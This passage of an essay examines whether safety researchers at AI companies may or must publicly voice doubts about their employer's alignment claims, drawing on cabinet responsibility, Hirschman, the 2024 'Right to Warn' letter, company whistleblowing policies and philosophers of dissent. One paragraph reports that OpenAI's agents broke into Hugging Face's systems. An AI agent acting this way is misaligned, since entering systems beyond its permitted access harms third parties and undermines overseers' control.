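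The rule that ministers must publicly support government policy also helps Parliament, which would have trouble holding the government responsible for an unpopular policy if any minister could disown it. Prime ministers have nevertheless suspended the rule on particular questions, letting ministers campaign on both sides of the 1975 referendum on European Community membership and the 2016 referendum on European Union membership. An AI company could similarly let staff disagree publicly about one question, such as how hard alignment will be, and expect them to support its position publicly on everything else.

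Ruth's position differs from Cook's in important ways. Ministers share in the government's power and can usually argue before it decides. The rule does not bind the governing party's other members of Parliament, who often criticise the government. By analogy, a company would have less reason to expect silence from a researcher who learned of the assumption when everyone else did than from the executives who adopted it. Cook also kept his seat in Parliament, so he could speak on the day he resigned. Ruth would lose her salary and her access to results, and an exit contract might still restrict what she could say. Telling someone to resign or keep quiet is less fair if she may have to keep quiet even after resigning.

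### Disagree and commit

Businesses have a similar maxim, "disagree and commit". People often trace it to Intel under Andrew Grove. Scott McNealy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, used a longer version that let staff agree and commit, disagree and commit, or get out of the way. Amazon later made it a leadership principle, which obliges its leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when doing so is uncomfortable, and to commit wholly once somebody has decided. A manager can't fairly ask Ruth to commit in this sense without ever having let her make her case.

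Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, explained the maxim "disagree and commit" in his 2016 letter to shareholders. He had doubted that a proposed Amazon Studios show would be interesting enough, and he didn't much like the business terms. When the team still wanted to go ahead, Bezos replied that he disagreed and committed, and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing they had ever made. Making the team convince him first would have slowed the decision.

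He then told all of Amazon's shareholders about his doubts, without naming the show. A founder can speak more freely than a researcher, but the story suggests that committing to a decision means helping it succeed and doesn't require hiding what one thinks of it. Ruth already meets that standard by working on methods she expects to fail.

In the same letter, Bezos recommended a light process for decisions that a company can reverse. Amazon can cancel the show if it flops. Ruth's company can also abandon a line of experiments, so it is reasonable to ask her to disagree and commit on decisions about them. But nobody can recall a model once the company has published its weights (the numbers that let anyone run it). Saving time by cutting an argument short matters much less for a decision like that.

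### When loyalty strengthens complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined the choice between leaving an organisation, which he called "exit", and trying to change it from within, which he called "voice". When an organisation is in decline, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the five researchers most worried about alignment leave Ruth's company, the managers will hear fewer objections just when they need more.

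Loyalty can prevent this. Members who feel attached to an organisation put up with more before they leave, and meanwhile look for ways to influence it. Hirschman thought loyalty helps when members believe that they or someone else can still improve matters. It also helps if they could leave and their managers know it. Ruth's objections carry more weight if her manager thinks she might otherwise resign. If she would never leave, he could ignore her without risking her departure.

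Hirschman's example of loyalty going wrong is the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. He drew on an account by James Thomson, who had worked there. Johnson would greet one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Objecting let the doubters feel they had done their duty and let their colleagues feel they had listened to the other side. Everyone knew in advance what the doubters would say, so it was easy to discount. Ruth could end up the same way if her manager opens each meeting by asking for "Ruth's 20 percent" and then moves to the next item. She would still be exercising voice, but her loyalty would only delay her departure.

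Hirschman noticed that this trap is worst in organisations that can do great harm to the public. Leaving doesn't protect a member from the harm, and the worse things get, the more the member may feel they need to stay to prevent the worst. Many people on AI safety teams could reason this way, and some would be right. But the same reasoning can justify staying no matter what happens. Ruth could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as a release decision that relied on the assumption and ignored the failed test.

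*Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, applies it to General James Mattis, who eventually resigned as defense secretary over disagreements with President Trump. In 2019 Mattis told *The Atlantic* that people who leave an administration owe it "some silence", though not for ever. He criticised Trump publicly in June 2020, about eighteen months after resigning, whereas Robin Cook had waited only a few hours. Defenders of internal dissent seldom specify how long the duty should last after someone leaves. The length could matter a great deal to someone in Ruth's position, because a warning about next year's models will be of little use in two years.

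### What AI companies ask of their staff

The companies' published rules don't require staff to keep all dissent internal. In its 2024 code of conduct, Google urges employees to speak up when they think something isn't right. In outside communications, including social media posts, they must not disclose confidential information or appear to speak for Google without authority. That is close to Gilbert's rule, since it leaves room for a personal opinion with a disclaimer. Anthropic went further in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

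Anthropic's policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a designated officer. OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy offers staff several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. Such channels mainly suit an employee who thinks somebody has broken a law or a company rule. Ruth thinks a premise is probably false, and a compliance officer can't do much about that. She needs a senior person who must answer her argument in writing, and ideally a way to take it to the board if the answer is poor. A company that wants its doubters to keep their disagreement inside should first set up both.

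A company may also restrict its staff more in practice than in its published rules. A manager can discourage panel appearances without writing anything down, and an employee who hopes for promotion may turn down panels even if nobody asks them to.

### Whether a share offering silences staff

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must be careful about publicity, and in 2026 this became a practical question for Anthropic's staff. The company announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, as NPR reported in *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. It had filed publicly by 27 October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November.

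Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a blog post by an investor who used to work on share offerings, describes how the limits loosen in stages. Until the public filing, US law forbids any offer of the shares, and it counts publicity that prepares the market for them as an offer. After the filing, the company may make oral offers and circulate a preliminary prospectus. Some restrictions last until 25 days after the listing, or 14 December for Anthropic. They bind the company and the banks that sell its shares.

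An ordinary employee who speaks only for herself is neither of these. But a researcher whom the company sends to a panel speaks on its behalf, so she could create a problem for it. Even then, the law is mainly aimed at talk that makes investors keener to buy. If Ruth's company were going public, its lawyers would worry more about an official representative promising that the methods would scale than about Ruth's personal estimate that they probably won't. Lawyers often find it simplest to tell everyone to say nothing, and staff may then mistake this precaution for a legal ban.

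The offering did not stop public argument about safety at Anthropic. Around the time of the filing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length to the critic Nathan Calvin in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei defended the company's record, conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and wrote that "something would be wrong" if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. He had more authority than a junior researcher and probably better access to lawyers, but his reply suggests that the rules do not forbid all public discussion of safety.

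A stock market listing may affect staff more through money and ownership than through speech rules. Critics quoted by McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety. A listing also makes Hajdin's argument against strong employee loyalty relevant. Hajdin thinks companies with publicly traded shares can change so radically that loyalty to them is bound to be limited. A researcher who joined because of a company's standards may later find that its owners have other priorities.

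The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* predicted on the day of the listing that many employees would become millionaires, if not billionaires. Insiders typically have to wait 90 to 180 days to sell, and until then a remark that lowers the share price costs them and their colleagues money. Once they have sold, they can afford to leave, and by Hirschman's reasoning managers should then listen to them more carefully.

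## The case for a right to warn: the 2024 open letter

Keeping disagreement inside a company works only if the company listens. On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that staff who see danger need somewhere else to take their concerns. Eleven were current or former staff at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies not to forbid staff to criticise their employer over risk, or punish them for it.

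Seven of the letter's 13 signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

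The signatories wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Everyone still at OpenAI signed anonymously, which fits that claim but doesn't prove it. A current employee might withhold their name to protect their shares, or merely to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. Kokotajlo had firmer grounds for fear. He had put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

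### The argument

The letter is short, and its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and manipulation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.
2. Scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks to an adequate level.
3. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how likely various harms are.
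4. The companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed corporate governance isn't enough to change this.
5. They have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the public can't rely on all of them to volunteer it.
6. So, as long as governments lack effective oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable.
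7. But broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections don't help enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories conclude that companies should remove these obstacles themselves.

Events at OpenAI supported the letter's point about corporate governance. The company's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a report on the letter, recalled that he was back within five days and most of the directors soon left. But Altman returned partly because the vast majority of employees threatened to quit if he didn't, and many of them held shares that stood to be worth millions. Staff can have the same financial reasons as their company to avoid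 oversight. This makes employees a less dependable check than the letter suggests, but its argument still holds, because a few people willing to speak are enough to inform the public.

Events in 2026 supported the claim that companies won't always volunteer what they know. In their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) recount how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three campaign for whistleblowers and are hardly neutral, but delays like these are what the open letter's signatories had predicted.

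Companies also publish more than they did in 2024. Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It removes some material before publication but gives the full text to at least 200 employees. The policy notes that these employees can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic thus relies on its staff to check what it tells the public, a role much like the one the letter said someone would have to fill.

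### What the letter asks for

The signatories called on companies to commit to four principles.

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit, such as shares that an employee has already earned.
2. It will help to provide a channel, with anonymity that can be verified, through which present and past staff can take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators, and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
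3. It will support a culture of open criticism and allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public or any of those three bodies, so long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate when present or past staff make confidential information about risks public, provided that other processes have failed first.

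The signatories qualify the last principle by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that once there is an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, they argue, staff should remain free to go to the public.

The letter's concession may appeal to defenders of internal dissent more than they expect, since it matches their view of where a worried employee should normally start. But it applies only if the reporting process reaches people outside the company, so an internal hotline would not be enough. Staff could also still go public if the process failed.

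The letter does not say that anyone *must* speak. People can have a right to do something without a duty to do it. Most adults, for example, may stand for parliament but don't have to. Ruth could decline the question every time someone asked it on her panel, and the letter would give no grounds to criticise her.

The letter's signatories did not accuse any particular company. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, later wrote to Altman and quoted the letter as stating that the employees had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That phrase isn't in the letter, whose argument mentions only "AI companies" in general. The signatories also addressed their demands to companies, not lawmakers, so the right they describe is protected only by a company's promise to respect it.

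### Whether disbelief is enough

Suppose there was no failed test, and Ruth has read the same published papers as everyone else in her field but finds her company's optimism unconvincing. Most of the letter is about people with hidden knowledge, so it's unclear whether it helps her.

Principle 1 does cover Ruth's remark. The signatories don't define "risk-related", but the term almost certainly includes a forecast that alignment methods will fail on much stronger models, and the wording doesn't require her to reveal a hidden fact. It doesn't require a personal disclaimer either, so the company would have to tolerate even a flat contradiction on the panel. Ruth's seven teammates might still have standing to rebuke her, because the principle limits only what the company may do. One can therefore accept both Gilbert's theory and the letter, since it may be wrong for the company to punish Ruth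 even if her remark wrongs her colleagues.

Principle 1's financial protection covers only vested benefits. If Ruth has $400,000 in vested shares, the company may not cancel them because of what she said. But the principle would not stop the company from denying her next year's bonus or a promotion, or a manager from quietly moving her off the best projects.

Principle 3 partly fills this gap. Under it, the company would commit to letting staff raise concerns with the public, and a company that dismissed Ruth for her answer could hardly claim to have done so. But the only general ban on retaliation is in principle 4, which protects people who reveal confidential information. Read literally, the letter protects someone who publishes the failed test more explicitly than someone who only says "one chance in five". The signatories can't have wanted that, and a company adopting their principles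 should ban retaliation against both.

Ruth's forecast reveals nothing confidential, so she doesn't need principle 4. The principle concedes that staff should take "concerns" to the anonymous process first, but it makes more sense to apply this only to confidential material, because the signatories base the concession on their wish to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. On that reading, Ruth can answer the chair without filing a report first.

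In the version of the case with the failed test, Ruth sends it through an adequate process. Three experts read it and tell her eight weeks later that the test was badly designed, but she still thinks it was sound. The letter doesn't say whether a process has "failed" when it merely fails to persuade the company. If it has, anyone who loses an argument may publish the evidence, but if it hasn't, a company can defeat the principle with a token review. A workable rule might be that the process has failed when nobody independent and competent has examined the evidence and given reasons. Under that rule, Ruth should keep the test confidential, though she could go on giving her forecast.

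The principles therefore cover more people than the argument behind them supports. If Ruth has only read published papers, the public learns little from her opinion that it couldn't learn from a university professor, and the companies' hidden knowledge is no reason to protect her. Still, protecting only employees who know hidden facts would be a mistake. An employee accused of disloyalty would have to produce the confidential evidence to show that she qualified, which would encourage the leaks that companies fear. Public and private grounds are also hard to separate in practice, because a researcher who sees internal results every day can't easily say how much of her 20 percent comes from them.

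The letter is less helpful to an employee who thinks the company *exaggerates* the danger. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues is 95 percent confident that the methods will scale and thinks the firm's public warnings about extinction are marketing. Some of the wording in principle 1 would cover him, because he is criticising the company's claims about risk. But he has no "risk-related concerns" of the sort the signatories had in mind, so principle 3 may not protect him, whereas Gilbert's rule treats pessimists and optimists alike.

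### Replies and objections

OpenAI responded on the day of publication. It agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said it was proud of its safety record, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to two measures that predated the letter, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, and VentureBeat noted that the company had announced the committee only a week before the letter. OpenAI's reply did not address the letter's four principles. Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks*.

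Critics complained that the signatories gave few details. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in that day's *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more, which could explain the lack of facts about tests and launches. Platformer also wanted to hear more about what safe development would look like, but the agreements explain that gap less well, since describing safe development requires no secrets. On the same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers.

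The letter was thin as a warning, but it mainly asked for permission to warn. People can show that they need this permission without first saying what they would warn about.

A more serious objection is that protecting whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied on this ground against laws containing whistleblower protections. OpenAI adds that its technology matters to national security. Principle 3 explicitly protects trade secrets, but principle 4 doesn't mention them, and the two can conflict. If Ruth's failed test involved a new training method, she might be unable to explain the danger without revealing the method. The requirement to avoid unnecessary disclosure helps, since she could report that the method failed without describing how it works. In some cases even that would reveal too much, and a regulator or independent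 expert would be a better audience than the public. These concerns don't justify stopping her from stating her forecast.

A company might also say that good internal channels make public criticism unnecessary. Aschenbrenner's story, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, suggests why the signatories weren't satisfied with them. Aschenbrenner said that he shared a memo about OpenAI's poor security with the board, and that the company admonished him for it and later dismissed him for leaking, although what he had shared contained nothing non-public. This is only his side of the story. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure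 may partly reflect how many people report internally first. Even so, it gives Ruth little reason to assume that an internal report is the safe option.

### What companies have adopted since

The companies have gone furthest on principle 1. In a statement after the letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI said it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, but it didn't promise never to bring them back. In its policy, Anthropic still promises not to let such terms discourage people, including job candidates and former employees, from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer will leave people free to reveal that the clause exists. Anthropic can change this policy, but it promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

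Both have adopted parts of principle 2. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, has an "AI Safety Concerns" category for any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. The examples include gaps in alignment, so Ruth's doubt would qualify even if she accused nobody of breaking a rule. She could report it anonymously, and OpenAI says it cannot identify her from the report's metadata. The compliance team would then consult experts and might pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

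Ruth might still be disappointed. The review is meant to check whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and the team can close the case if they are. The policy asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate, and adds that if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most decisions, but it doesn't tell Ruth whether the assumption is true. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, but noted that it doesn't describe an appeal or a direct route to the safety committee.

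Ruth would have a harder time at Anthropic, whose anonymous channel is for reports that someone has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic says its published procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy. For other worries, the company lists a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. But its board receives quarterly updates on reports about the scaling policy, and a report about the officer in charge of that policy must reach at least one board member.

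Neither company's channel leads to an independent expert organisation of the kind the letter called for. OpenAI assures staff that they may report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but the authorities it describes are regulators, law enforcement and other public bodies.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, Koch reports, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety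 concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If OpenAI and its staff had agreed on a process for raising concerns with an outside expert body, as principle 2 proposes, the two sides would at least have had less to dispute.

Companies have made less progress on Principle 3. OpenAI's policy promises to protect robust disagreement, but only describes "internal" disagreement. It neither forbids Ruth to give a personal opinion on a panel nor promises to let her. Anthropic's non-disparagement commitment comes closer because it expressly refers to staff raising safety concerns in public, though it deals only with contracts.

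Google DeepMind is harder to assess because, according to AIWI, it had not published its whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Neither had Meta or xAI. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had given Google an average of 4.9, just above OpenAI's 4.8 and Anthropic's 4.7, on criteria where the best marks were 10. A researcher considering a job at Google DeepMind can't read the policy before joining, though it may be as good as a published one.

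Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted principle 4 in its published policies. OpenAI lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct, and says that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that European law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an employee has already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. This is close to what the signatories asked for, but OpenAI doesn't offer it to staff elsewhere. Ruth's forecast alone would not break the rule against leaks, but she could not explain what it was based on if somebody on the panel asked.

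## The case that disbelieving staff ought to speak

The right to warn leaves Ruth free to decline to answer the chair's question. Three philosophers have given reasons why people in positions like hers must sometimes speak. Richard De George bases the duty on the harm that speaking would prevent, Michael Davis on the employee's own part in a wrong, and Jennifer Lackey on what people owe to others who may come to believe something false. All three write mostly about people who know something, for example that a product is dangerous or that an accusation is only a rumour. But Ruth has only a forecast, and she estimates a one-in-five chance that her company is right.

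### Speaking to prevent harm

De George, a business ethicist, proposed a set of conditions that The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework in its field. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the version for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
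2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They are *obliged* to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
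5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Ruth's case meets the first condition only on a generous reading, since nobody can know that a model that doesn't exist yet *will* do serious harm. But uncertainty alone would be an odd reason to ignore a danger. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the methods fail on much stronger models, a 25 percent chance that her company would then release such a model anyway, and a 10 percent chance that the release would kill a great many people. The chance of all three happening is 2 percent. An engineer who thought a crowded bridge had a 2 percent chance of collapsing would surely call that serious.

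The fourth condition is much harder for a forecaster to meet. An engineer worried about a fuel tank can show the crash tests, whereas Ruth has one failed test of methods that the company will go on improving. An impartial observer might start by giving the methods a 50 percent chance of scaling. The observer might also think that methods that were going to scale would still fail such a test 30 percent of the time, and that methods that weren't would fail it 90 percent of the time. After seeing the result, the observer should put the chance that the methods will scale at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25 percent. This observer now roughly agrees with Ruth, but isn't convinced that the company is wrong. The test better supports the more modest claim that the company shouldn't have sounded so sure.

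One answer on a panel will almost never meet the fifth condition either. If ten researchers spoke, the company might delay a release, but each could correctly conclude that their own remark would probably change nothing. If people have a duty to speak only when they have strong evidence that it will work, all ten may stay silent.

De George therefore gives Ruth no duty to speak. He had reason to be strict, because whistleblowers are often punished severely. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that employers demote, bully and fire them, and that some even go to prison, which makes it hard to regard whistleblowing as a duty. De George's conditions for *permission* fit Ruth less well. They make sense for an engineer who is about to take internal evidence to the newspapers. Making Ruth go to the board before she may answer a question with a number would be excessive, and his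 wording doesn't require it. He writes that workers may go public *if* the first three conditions hold, which leaves open whether they may sometimes do so when the conditions don't hold.

### Complicity in the work

Davis thought that De George's kind of theory did not fit what people know about real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he complains of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule" and tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony could not save the seven astronauts, who were already dead, yet most people would agree that he was right to testify.

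Davis's explanation is that an employee who keeps quiet can become complicit. As Jing summarises this view in *Speaking Truth to Power*, members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if doing so lets them avoid complicity in it. Complicity is wrong in itself, so the employee doesn't need strong evidence that speaking will prevent anything. Defenders of the older theory reply that a false record of the *Challenger* disaster would have been a harm, and that Boisjoly helped prevent it. That may rescue the theory in his case, though it stretches "harm" far beyond the physical damage caused by dangerous products.

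The complicity view explains why Ruth might have a duty that an outside professor with the same opinion doesn't have. She builds the methods, and her name may be on the papers the company cites when it says the methods will scale. But she can be complicit only if someone is doing wrong, and being mistaken about the future is not wrongdoing. If her managers studied the failed test carefully and still honestly expect the methods to scale, Ruth is working for people she disagrees with, which is an ordinary part of having a job.

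Suppose instead that the managers read the test, privately lowered their own estimates to 40 percent, and left the announcement on the website because investors liked it. The company is then misleading the public, and Ruth's reputation helps make the announcement believable. On Davis's view, she has a reason to correct the impression even if nobody will change their plans. But she rarely knows what her managers privately think. A company would publish the same optimistic claim whether it sincerely believed it or was cynically repeating it, and an employee who is already frustrated may be too quick to assume cynicism.

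She could also stop being complicit by taking her name off the paper, asking the company to add a sentence about the failed test, or moving to work that doesn't support the claim. If one of these removes her contribution to the misleading impression, the complicity argument no longer requires her to say anything on a panel. It would require more if the company sent her out to reassure people.

Jing also describes a view, defended by Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, that disclosure is part of how an organisation corrects itself. They start from the fact that people in an organisation hold connected roles and depend on one another to perform them. For a safety researcher, this is the most natural argument, because her job is to find out whether the methods work. On this view, Ruth clearly has to report the failed test to her colleagues. But Jing objects that the view relies on organisations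 that are already transparent and well run, and it gives Ruth less guidance when her company is neither.

### Objecting to what is false or unwarranted

Lackey's (2018) argument in *The Duty to Object* applies better to a forecast, because it doesn't depend on the company having done wrong or on a disaster being preventable. Lackey holds that people have a duty to object to claims they take to be "false or unwarranted". The duty is partly moral, since false claims can ruin lives, and partly epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge and belief for their own sake. If you know that a colleague is relying on an inaccurate data set and say nothing, the colleague can fairly be annoyed with you even if nothing practical depended on the data.

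Lackey defines an objection as an assertion that someone adds to a conversation to correct the record. The speaker needn't expect anyone to accept it and may intend only to have the dissent noted. Ruth could therefore do her duty with an answer that changes nobody's mind, even though such an answer would be pointless under De George's fifth condition.

Because the duty covers unwarranted claims, Ruth can object without knowing that her company's claim is false. She may well know that the evidence doesn't support stating it flatly. Her colleague who puts the chance at 55 percent may know this too, which would give even her grounds to object to "we can align much stronger models" when the honest version is "we think we probably can". The duty applies to pessimistic claims too. If the company told the public that disaster was certain without new methods, the colleague who is 95 percent confident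 in the present ones ought to object.

Aird points out in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that knowing one ought to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to do it well. Ruth would object badly if she announced that the methods will fail, because she would be replacing one overconfident claim with another. It would be better to say that nobody can be sure yet, that she would give the methods one chance in five of working, and that some well-informed people would give a higher number.

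Lackey treats the duty to object as an "imperfect" one, like charity, which leaves people some choice about when and how they fulfil it. They needn't object to everything they think false, which would be impossible, just as a person who gives to Oxfam needn't also give to every other good cause. But the choice can disappear. If a child is drowning in front of you and you can easily save it, you can't decide to help a different child next month instead. Lackey's equivalent is a cancer scientist at a conference who hears another participant speak hopefully about a treatment that the scientist has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. The scientist can usually choose where to correct the field's mistakes, but ought to correct this one now.

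Like that scientist, Ruth on her panel is an expert who has been asked directly about her own work. But the scientist had three years of failed treatments to justify saying that a treatment doesn't work, and Ruth has one failed test, which justifies much less. This affects what she should say more than whether she should speak, because she can report her real degree of doubt without claiming more than her evidence supports.

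Lackey also thinks the duty belongs to groups, whose members bear larger or smaller shares of it. Suppose three people at a department meeting hear a colleague say, wrongly, that the dean is resigning. Once one of them corrects the mistake, the other two don't need to speak. If nobody does, all three are open to criticism. This resolves the case of the ten researchers who each expect their remark to be useless, because their group has a duty to make sure somebody corrects the record. Ruth can reasonably stay silent if several of her colleagues have already given their estimates in public, but more of the duty falls on her if none has.

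Each person's share of the duty also depends on what they know, how much others respect them, and what they would risk by speaking. Lackey's example is a tenured professor who hears a sexist remark and has a greater duty to object than a junior colleague with no job security. By the same reasoning, a well-known team lead who has sold enough stock to buy a house has more of a duty than a new researcher whose visa depends on the job. In practice, those with the greater duty often face more pressure to stay quiet, because the people audiences would take most seriously are usually closest to management.

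People who object constantly also lose their audience. According to Lackey, people can raise only a limited number of objections that others will take into account, so they should choose them carefully. If Ruth corrects every cheerful sentence her company publishes, journalists will soon stop asking for her views. This gives her a reason to save her public doubts for claims that matter, and the claim that the company can align much stronger models surely matters enough.

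### When listeners take silence for assent

A duty to speak would be more pressing if people took Ruth's silence to mean that she agreed. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks listeners are generally entitled to assume that a silent person accepts what was said, unless the exchange isn't really a conversation or something else explains the silence better. He reasons that conversation is cooperative, so someone who silently rejects a claim risks misleading others about both the claim and their own opinion. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, calls this principle from Goldberg's 2020 book "No-Silent-Rejection" and argues that it doesn't hold universally.

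Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, more firmly rejects the rule that people may take silence as acceptance, using an earlier version of Goldberg's argument. People keep quiet because they are saving their objections for something more important, have less power than the speaker, are shy, come from a culture that discourages open disagreement, or are tired and thinking about their errands. Silence can also communicate many things, including disapproval, and others often can't tell which. Lackey concludes that these reasons are too common to count as exceptions. In the chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg defends the rule even for conversations under oppression, where silence typically reflects many things other than acceptance. He argues that the entitlement to take silence as acceptance helps explain the wrong people suffer when others silence them.

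Lackey seems right that silence is weak evidence of agreement in most conversations, and Goldberg's principle, even if it is correct, covers only some of Ruth's silences. A claim on a company's website isn't part of a conversation with its staff, so readers can't infer much from Ruth's silence about it. But if the chair of the panel remarks, "So your company has this under control," and Ruth moves on to describe her latest experiment, many listeners will reasonably think she agrees. She can prevent this by saying that she would rather not answer. Listeners may still guess at her reasons, but she won't have let them assume she agrees.

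The misunderstanding can also happen inside the company. If an executive presents the claim to a hundred safety researchers, asks for questions, and gets only one, about the schedule, the executive may conclude that the team is convinced and repeat the claim to the board with more confidence.

### How much a company's silence reveals

People outside a company rarely observe one person's silence, but they may be reassured that no one on its safety staff has publicly disagreed. A simple calculation shows when this lack of public disagreement should reassure them.

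Suppose the company has 100 safety staff. Outsiders think it equally likely that 60 of them disbelieve the official view or that only 10 do. Each disbeliever has a 5 percent chance of saying so publicly this year, independently of the others, and the year passes without anyone doing so. Each disbeliever stays quiet with probability 0.95, so the chance that they all do is:

- 0.95^60, or about 0.046, if there are 60 of them;
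- 0.95^10, or about 0.599, if there are 10.

Because the two cases were equally likely to begin with, outsiders who hear nothing can lower their estimate of the chance that 60 disbelieve from 50 percent to 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.599), or about 7 percent.

Now suppose the company makes its staff promise not to criticise it, and the chance that any one disbeliever speaks falls to 0.1 percent. The probability that all stay silent is then 0.999^60, or about 0.942, if 60 disbelieve, and 0.999^10, or about 0.990, if 10 do. Given silence, the chance that 60 disbelieve is 0.942 / (0.942 + 0.990), or about 49 percent. Outsiders learn almost nothing from the silence, even though nobody has kept a technical secret from them.

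The same method shows what they learn when somebody does speak. The table gives the chance that 60 disbelieve.

| Staff who dissent publicly | Each disbeliever speaks with probability 5% | Each disbeliever speaks with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 49% |
| One | 32% | 85% |
| Two | 75% | 97% |

If staff speak fairly freely, outsiders would expect about three dissenters when 60 staff disbelieve, and usually none or one when 10 do. A single dissenter should therefore make outsiders less worried than they were at 50 percent. Under the silence rule, even one dissenter is surprising and makes them much more worried. So the public would learn most from Ruth's answer at a company that tries hardest to stop her from giving it.

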